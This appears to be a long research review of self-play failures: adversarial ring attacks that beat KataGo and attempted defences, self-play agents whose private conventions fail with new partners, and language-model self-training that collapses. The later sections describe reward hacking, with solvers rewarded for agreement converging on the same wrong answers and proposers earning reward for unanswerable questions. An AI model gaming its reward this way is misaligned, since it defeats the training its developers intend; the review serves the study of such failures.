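Humans can adapt the strategy better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and used the strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot available on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

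### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all of its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing a very large group usually decides the game.

The attack has four stages:

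1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it.

KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside the ring, which would free up liberties, or by connecting the ring to its other stones. It passes up many chances to do either, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

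In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of the games KataGo lost, this estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often one move before.

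### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo could be made robust by training on examples of the attack, by repeated rounds of attack and defence, or by a different kind of network. The table gives the attackers' win rates at three depths of search. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Defended network | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the network's |
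|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

**Training on known positions.** In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker never beat the resulting network, but after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, it won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% of the compute used for the defence.

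They also found the gift attack, which does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from capturing one in return. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network, then produced the ring attacker in the table's third row.

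In each of nine rounds, KataGo first played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. This resembles a small league with one main agent and one exploiter. With 256 visits, KataGo soon beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games, and it continued to beat the earlier ones.

The final network still lost to new attacks. One new attacker, which had never played against the networks from the earlier rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final network. It won 4% at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the defence made it harder to find attacks that work against deep search. But the attacker from the ninth round shows that such attacks exist.

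All of these attackers built rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. A human who knows how to stop one can stop them all, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Testing the defence thoroughly also took far more compute than training it, with 5,114 GPU-days for the nine attackers and 282 for the nine defences. Each attacker was a retrained version of the one before it, so the experiment does not show what a league with more varied exploiters could achieve.

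KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they built up their evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. So Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker.

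The attacker in this test had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer, counting its earlier training against KataGo. That makes the 78% less striking, but even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

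It is unclear whether today's KataGo still has the weakness. Its training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. These networks are stronger, but no one seems to have published an attempt to attack them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Their own transformer had only 16 layers and far less training, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would judge rings correctly.

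### Why KataGo misjudges rings

One explanation is that the network represents groups incorrectly. In a post that the forum user luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network learns something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up the liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as safe.

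Tests that change a single stone support this. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and swapped the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. Tseng and colleagues built a similar position on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but their transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

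Wang and colleagues also compared activity inside KataGo's network on positions with and without a ring. The clearest differences were in a few channels of layer 26, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. The original error may occur in an earlier layer, but these results are strong evidence that the network processes rings differently and evaluates them incorrectly.

They do not explain why training failed to correct the error. A second explanation is that self-play rarely exposes it. Wu estimates that the faulty counting method works in more than 99.9% of natural games. If both players consider a ring safe, neither has a reason to surround it, so the network gets little practice with the cases it gets wrong. After the transformer result, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

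One of their failed experiments fits this explanation. They started an attacker from KataGo's own weights and trained it against KataGo, but its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had made clear progress. An attacker that initially evaluates positions as KataGo does may have trouble finding KataGo's mistakes, although this was a single run and it might have improved later.

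KataGo trained on many rings in the nine rounds and still failed on new variations, so lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to have learned which particular rings are dangerous without learning a general rule.

A third possible cause is the search, which may rarely examine the attacker's unusual moves because KataGo's own network assigns them low probabilities. Search cannot be the original cause, since KataGo also loses without it, but neglecting these moves may help explain why extra search corrects the error so slowly. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them. In five harder positions, from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

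The attacker also adapts to deeper search by setting traps that take longer to close. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million visits.

The gift attack looks more like a problem of limited search. Its success drops sharply above about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo without search. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggests that this attack and one of the newer ring attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect.

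Three experiments would help separate these causes:

- **Give KataGo's search the attacker's network on the attacker's turns.** If KataGo then avoids the trap with the same number of visits, its model of the opponent is partly to blame. Wang and colleagues did the reverse when they gave the attacker KataGo's network.
- **Train the same network without ordinary self-play.** Both teams suggest policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's algorithm, but neither tried them. If the resulting program judges rings correctly, ordinary self-play was probably at fault.
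- **Use self-play on a board where rings are common.** In the forum thread, luigi raises the idea of training on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board are joined. If this removed the weakness, the problem would be that rings are rare in normal games, and not that the opponent is a copy.

### Does a rare blunder matter?

For many uses, a rare blunder is acceptable in a program whose average play is superhuman. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Someone who uses it to review an ordinary game will seldom see a ring of stones that it misjudges.

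But how often the blunder occurs depends on the opponent. The same network that rarely faces a dangerous ring in natural games lost 97% of its games to an opponent that built one every time. An average over past games is therefore a poor guide when the opponent can choose the positions. An attacker doesn't need large resources either. Pelrine beat a KGS bot using only game records and practice, without access to its weights.

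The blunders are also ones that people would avoid. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if an observer could never substantially improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who lacks hindsight. None of the defended versions of KataGo meets this standard, because an amateur could take over at the right moment and capture the stones inside the ring.

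In Go, such a failure means losing one game. Wang and colleagues are more concerned about similar failures in automated financial trading and self-driving vehicles, where a single failure could be disastrous no matter how well the system performs on average.

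## Cooperative games: conventions that work only with copies

KataGo loses to opponents trained to beat it, but an agent that trained with copies of itself as partners can fail even with strangers who are trying to help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent prepares for the human's best reply, which would leave it with 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent counts on the human to help it reach 8 points and gets 1 when the human makes a mistake. Cooperation can also fail when both play well, because two good ways of playing can be incompatible.

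### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play learner can earn 1 with its copy by settling on any of the nine levers. The choice depends on chance, such as the learner's random starting weights. Two learners from separate training runs therefore match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have earned 0.9 every time.

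The rules single out only the tenth lever, because the other nine are interchangeable. Suppose each player chooses the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Their expected payoff is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1, its highest value.

Taking the copy's response into account does not help. For each of the ten levers, always choosing it is a best response to itself, so all ten policies are performatively stable. The nine that pay 1 are performatively optimal, but they are the wrong choice with a stranger.

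The example assumes that the levers have no labels. People often coordinate on some feature outside the payoffs, such as a well-known place to meet in New York, but this works only if both people attach the same meaning to it.

### The gap between self-play and cross-play

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If A and B are two runs, and A₁ is the policy that run A learned for the first player, their cross-play score is

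XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where J is the expected return. Researchers average this over many pairs of runs and compare it with the average self-play score. In the lever game, self-play scores 1 and cross-play 0.11.

Hu and colleagues measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can use a limited supply of hints to point out a partner's cards of one colour or rank. They try to build five stacks of five cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Twelve agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points when each played with a copy of itself, but 2.52 when they played with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", which its partner took to mean "play your second card".

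Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Each of 60 people played with one of three kinds of partner: an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a small population of agents, or one trained with a model that imitated human players. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

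The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they relied on everyone moving in one direction around a ring, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The advantage over self-play agents was statistically significant only when the analysis left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which the human did not cooperate. With those games included, the p-value was 0.06.

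These early experiments did not separate clashing conventions from unfamiliarity. A self-play agent may understand its partner's plan but fail because it has never seen a plate on that counter. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) collected positions from games between different runs and started further self-play from them. In the three original kitchens with a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores, cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198, from 138 to 193 and from 59 to 140. The combined gap fell by more than half, so unfamiliar positions explain much of it. But this training gave each learner some information about the other runs, and a considerable gap remained in two of the three kitchens.

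### Randomising over symmetries

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, prevents a learner from relying on arbitrary labels. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1, or swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. The method adds three steps to self-play:

1. List the game's symmetries.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a random symmetry for each player, and translate everything that player sees and does accordingly.
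3. Train as usual on the shared reward.

The learner still plays with its own copy, but the two no longer share labels. The objective is the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over random symmetries φ, instead of J(π₁, π₂). If a learner always chooses the third lever, its copy is now equally likely to pull any of the nine, so its average reward is 0.11 in training as well. Choosing the tenth lever still gives 0.9.

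In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. A code such as "red means play your newest card" stops working, because the partner may see the red hint as blue. The table shows the average scores of 12 agents per method. Some agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which encouraged them to rely on the literal content of hints.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
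|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play improved cross-play performance with almost no loss in self-play, but it does not remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colours alike, so relabelling them does not change it.

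Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed only in their random seed, so a high score with other runs did not guarantee a high score with people.

The main drawback of Other-Play is that developers have to know the symmetries in advance. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by using a larger entropy bonus, the same kind of reward for randomness that makes regularised self-play converge. The paper proves that, in an idealised setting, a strong enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. After training, the agent always takes its most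 probable action.

A calculation for the lever game shows that the shared policy can still be poor. A strong bonus keeps both players close to random, so they match on each lever about equally often, and the nine levers with a reward of 1 look slightly better than the tenth. Once the players stop acting randomly, they choose among those nine again and earn 0.11 on average.

### Training with many partners

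Fictitious co-play varies the partners instead of the labels. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 separate self-play agents for Overcooked. They kept three snapshots of each agent: one before training, one at about half its final reward, and one at the end. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 frozen policies.

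The separate runs supply partners with different conventions, and the early snapshots supply partners with different levels of skill. Since the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. In competitive games, pools of past opponents mainly prevent cycling.

Adding early snapshots to a training pool of finished agents raised deliveries from 4.7 to 10.6 soups per game when the partner was a model of human play. With untrained partners, deliveries rose from 1.0 to 8.6, though the pool with snapshots had included similar partners. Adding more runs had a smaller effect, with 8.4 deliveries for 4 runs, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128. In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents from self-play, from a jointly trained population or from training with a human model. Participants also preferred it to all three.

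A pool of training partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour found in the pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a fictitious co-play agent that added onions when its human partner wanted to cook tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. Another approach is to vary the task. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play across many environments cooperated with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that such training might force agents to learn more general ways of coordinating.

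### Language models as partners

Language models bring shared knowledge to a game, but they do not always use it in the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested them on nine simple problems. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without affecting the score, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game for 1 point.

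Signalling earns 10 if both players use the same code, but it averages 0 with a stranger who is equally likely to use either of the two possible codes. Removing the wall guarantees 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Both described their choice as the usual or natural one.

Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made them do worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. Once told, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. The models seemed to expect a copy to share their idea of a natural code, but they had no consistent code.

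Labels can also create a second plausible answer. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Giving all models a written rule against arbitrary conventions helped them choose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game, but made them too cautious in tasks that required players to form a convention as they went along.

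Results from late 2026 are much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write policies as computer programs that would work with independently written partners. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program, but could run it only with a copy of the program or with partners the model had written. The table averages the results over six kitchens from OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game that hides some information from the players. Scores can fall below zero because mistakes lose points.

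| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs by different models also worked well together. Separate runs of one model share everything the model learned before the task, and different models learn from similar text, so the partners were not fully independent. But familiarity with the benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole result, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also coordinated well in two newly designed ones.

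### Where the gap stands

In Hanabi, agents from separate training runs now play together almost as well as copies of the same agent do, but they still do worse with human-like partners. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with two kinds of bot. One kind, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), was trained on a large collection of human games. The other, Will-Hanabi, follows a set of written conventions that many human players use.

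| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

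With the entropy bonus, all the runs learned the same way of playing, which closed the gap between them. But humans play differently, so the agents were no better as partners for the bots trained on human games. The network in the last row trained by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from the program's moves, so it learned human conventions from the program while gaining skill through self-play.

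Cross-play between runs is a better guide to how agents from different developers will coordinate when those developers use the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 versions of Other-Play in the cooperative card game Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 when paired with agents from other runs of the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from different versions. The test covered only one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions.

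It is still unclear how well the newest agents coordinate with people, because Chirra and colleagues tested them only with bots. Their work shows that the training goal matters as much as ability. When they told the models to maximise the self-play score instead of coordination with strangers, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

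## Strategy collapse when language models train against themselves

The two main ways for a language model to train against itself are to play both sides of a game, as AlphaZero does, and to split into a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Either kind of training can narrow to a few behaviours or tasks, after which the model stops improving or gets worse. The causes differ because a game's rules determine who won, whereas no similar rules determine whether an invented maths question makes sense.

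### One model on both sides

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. The prompt states which side the model is playing, and on each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a move. The reward comes only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The update weights each side's text by that side's own result, so it follows the partial rule.

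The aim was to improve general reasoning, not just game play. After 400 steps of self-play training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on eight tests of maths and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against a single fixed opponent. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against another language model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner improved at first and then levelled off. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model, by contrast, won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

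Liu and colleagues conclude that the first learner was exploiting a static opponent, while self-play kept the challenge constant. The win rates alone are not enough to support this, because any learner that improves will win more often against a fixed opponent, and a learner that is cycling through strategies can also beat recent versions of itself slightly more than half the time. Self-play also did better on the reasoning tests, which are stronger evidence. But the comparison used one fixed opponent at a time, so training against a varied pool might have worked as well.

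Self-play also needed a change to the learning rule. One side often has an advantage, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the results for each role in each game. They subtract this baseline, b, from the result R:

A = R − b

Training then reinforces the model's text in proportion to A, the reward minus the player's baseline. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest. The baselines are 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, so a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

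Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 training iterations, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, responses stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters, and the average rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the updates. Because the reward depends only on the moves, it may also have given the model little incentive to keep reasoning.

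### Proposers and solvers

Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two methods from 2025, have a model write its own training tasks. In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short computer program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program, and the solver predicts the output. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this loop with simple rewards. The solver receives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and the proposer receives the share of the solver's attempts that are wrong. If the solver is right in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.75.

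R-Zero has no interpreter. A proposer and a solver start from the same base model and take turns training, each against a frozen copy of the other. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (share of the batch with similar wording)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for repetition. If five of ten answers agree, the first term is 0.5, the maximum. If nine agree, it is 0.1, because the question is probably too easy. The solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty and earns 1 whenever its answer matches the most common one, whether or not that answer is right.

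R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver agrees with itself half the time, so the two roles are not strict opponents. But this is still a case of performative learning, because each role is part of the other's environment. The solver determines the proposer's reward, and the proposer writes the data that the next solver learns from.

### New wording, old skills

R-Zero's early gains shrink with further training. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran it for five rounds. A 4B model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. An 8B model's score fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed above its starting score of 49.2.

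Li and colleagues trace the decline to what they call a diversity illusion. R-Zero penalises similar wording only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse question types from earlier rounds, much as a game-playing agent can cycle back to old strategies. The proposer can also change a question's story but keep the solution method. For example, a question about the legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of different vehicles, but the same pair of equations solves both. During training, R-Zero's repetition penalty fell while repetition of the underlying skills rose. GPT-4o classified 71% of the questions as equivalent to an earlier one at first, and 84% by the end.

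R-Diverse changes how the proposer's penalty measures repetition:

1. A second language model translates each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral variable names in place of chickens or cars.
2. Another network turns the program into a list of numbers, so that similar solution methods get similar lists.
3. The proposer pays a penalty if a question is too close to any single earlier question, or to the earlier questions on average.
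4. The solver trains on a mixture in which 30% of the questions come from previous rounds.

The 4B model then improved over all five rounds, to 52.6, and the 8B model reached 56.5. Without the memory of earlier rounds, the 4B model reached only 49.6, and without the comparison of solution methods it reached 50.5. Both changes helped, but GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's final questions equivalent to an earlier one.

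*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the proposer can write by banning a random 15% or 25% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch. Tokens that the answer format requires are exempt. The proposer cannot rely on a fixed template, because some of the template's tokens may be unavailable in the next batch. The table shows the solver's average score on six maths tests after five rounds.

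| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero without dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| With 15% of tokens banned | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| With 25% of tokens banned | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The 8B model gained 4.4 points from the heavier version compared with training without dropout. About 70% of this gain came from two short competition exams, whose scores vary a lot between runs, and the score on one of the larger tests fell by 1.8 points. The 4B model gained only 1.0 point from the lighter version and lost 1.8 with the heavier one, perhaps because a small model has fewer ways to rephrase a question without spoiling it.

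A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the questions themselves improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers another model could confirm, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions written with dropout averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on questions written without it.

Without dropout, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. A standard measure of word overlap stayed flat throughout, so developers who monitored only the wording would have missed the narrowing.

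### What the rules of a game can check

Dineen and colleagues suggest that self-play in language collapses easily because it has no equivalent of a game's rules. In chess, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, regardless of what the players believe. A player who wants to create a difficult position has to find one that really is difficult, or a good opponent will show that it isn't.

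An invented question has no such check. Suppose the proposer writes, "A farmer's chickens and rabbits have 20 legs in total. How many rabbits are there?" Any number from 0 to 5 fits. If half the solver's answers happen to agree on 3, R-Zero gives the proposer the highest reward and then trains the solver to answer 3. A good question of medium difficulty would earn the proposer the same reward.

Dineen and colleagues found many such errors. With or without dropout, the proposer's own answers were correct for 56% to 81% of questions in the first round, but for only 32% to 39% in the last. In the final round at 8B, 1,408 of the questions written with dropout fell within the required range of difficulty. According to GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, 1,112 of these made sense but only 325 came with a correct answer. Without dropout, 510 questions fell within the range, 465 made sense and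 163 came with a correct answer. Dropout produced more usable questions but also a larger share of wrong answers.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the same pattern beyond these methods. It concluded that training a model on its own output works where something can check the answers, as in code and maths, but that performance degrades elsewhere. R-Zero shows that working in maths does not guarantee such a check, since its questions are mathematical but its answers come only from agreement among the solver's own responses.

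### Which tasks enter training

Pu and colleagues tested whether stability depends more on the reward or on which tasks enter the training data. They trained a 4B model with and without a gate that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They also varied both rewards. The solver's reward came either from the interpreter or from the share of its 16 answers to a task that agreed. The proposer's reward depended on the solver's accuracy, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

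The tasks used either Python programs or a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
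| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every version collapsed without the gate, but even a solver rewarded only for agreement improved greatly with it. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the gate. In the small language, however, a solver rewarded by the interpreter stayed close to its original accuracy without any gate, because every program already had a single correct output. The source of the reward therefore also matters when the tasks are unambiguous.

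The collapse in Python had a different cause under each type of reward. When the reward came from the interpreter, the training data filled with programs whose outputs depended on chance or on how the computer displays decimals, so the reward carried little information. When the reward came from agreement among the solver's own answers, the solver learned to repeat the same wrong answer, and within about 200 steps its answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct.

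Rewarding agreement creates a cooperative game among copies of the solver, like the game with ten levers. If the other 15 answers are all "7", answering "7" earns 1 and anything else earns 1/16. Any unanimous answer, right or wrong, is therefore a best response to itself. Once all the answers agree, they earn the same reward, so a method that reinforces only above-average answers has nothing left to reinforce.

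Pu and colleagues also report the paradoxical result that, in Python, training collapsed faster with a proposer that used the interpreter when the gate was off and agreement supplied the solver's reward. They suggest that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver reaches false agreement most quickly. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of the gate, which admits only clean tasks. In the small language, the same kind of proposer also left the solver with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%. They did observe the faster collapse in Python, but their explanation for it needs more evidence.

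When the gate let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy alone would have given a developer little warning of the collapse, since it was still 65.1% when the gate let through 20% of these programs but 0.4% when it let through 40%.

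A strict gate on new tasks prevented collapse but did not keep the solver improving indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data, mainly because few were still suitably difficult for the solver. Progress slowed once new tasks became rare and stopped after the solver had exhausted the old ones.

### When a new round adds nothing new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of stagnation. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. Their measure, learnable information gain, is the average prediction error on the new text minus the average error on the old text. If the small model fits the old round exactly, the gain equals

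KL(new, old) + H(new) − H(old)

where KL measures how much the new round's distribution differs from the old one and H is entropy, here a measure of variety.

The gain can be zero even if the new round differs from the previous one. Suppose one round contains four types of question in equal numbers and the next contains only one of those types. The small model gives each type a probability of ¼, so it predicts the new questions exactly as well as the old ones. The gain is correctly zero, because the narrower data contain nothing new.

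Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4B model. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy on held-out maths problems peaked at 43.0%. By round 15, accuracy had fallen to 28.9%. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model had lost solutions it could previously find. Four common warning signs, including variety of wording, did not predict the decline. Across six training methods, the gain fell below a set threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

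Their own method, ATRI, gives more weight to novel examples and stops training when the information gain stays low for two rounds. It averaged 53.6 on seven maths tests with the 4B model, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse in the same experiment. Stopping early contributed about twice as much as the weighting. The evidence therefore better supports using information gain to tell when self-training has stopped helping than using it to make the improvement last longer.

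The gate and the information gain detect different faults. A thousand valid programs that all require the same skill would pass the gate, while a round of nonsense would probably have a high information gain because the small model could not predict it. Training seems to need tasks that are both valid and new. The gated Python runs support this, since they avoided collapse but stopped improving when suitable new tasks ran out.

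### Inventing games instead of questions

Having a language model invent games is one way to get tasks that are both valid and new. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from SPIRAL's three games and generated 26 more. The model writes only the code specific to each game, such as the rules for which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see.

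Code that runs may still implement the wrong game, so a second model writes its own version from the same description. The system plays both versions from the same random starting points and rejects the game if any outcomes differ. Changes to rules, board sizes and notation turn the 29 games into 336 variants.

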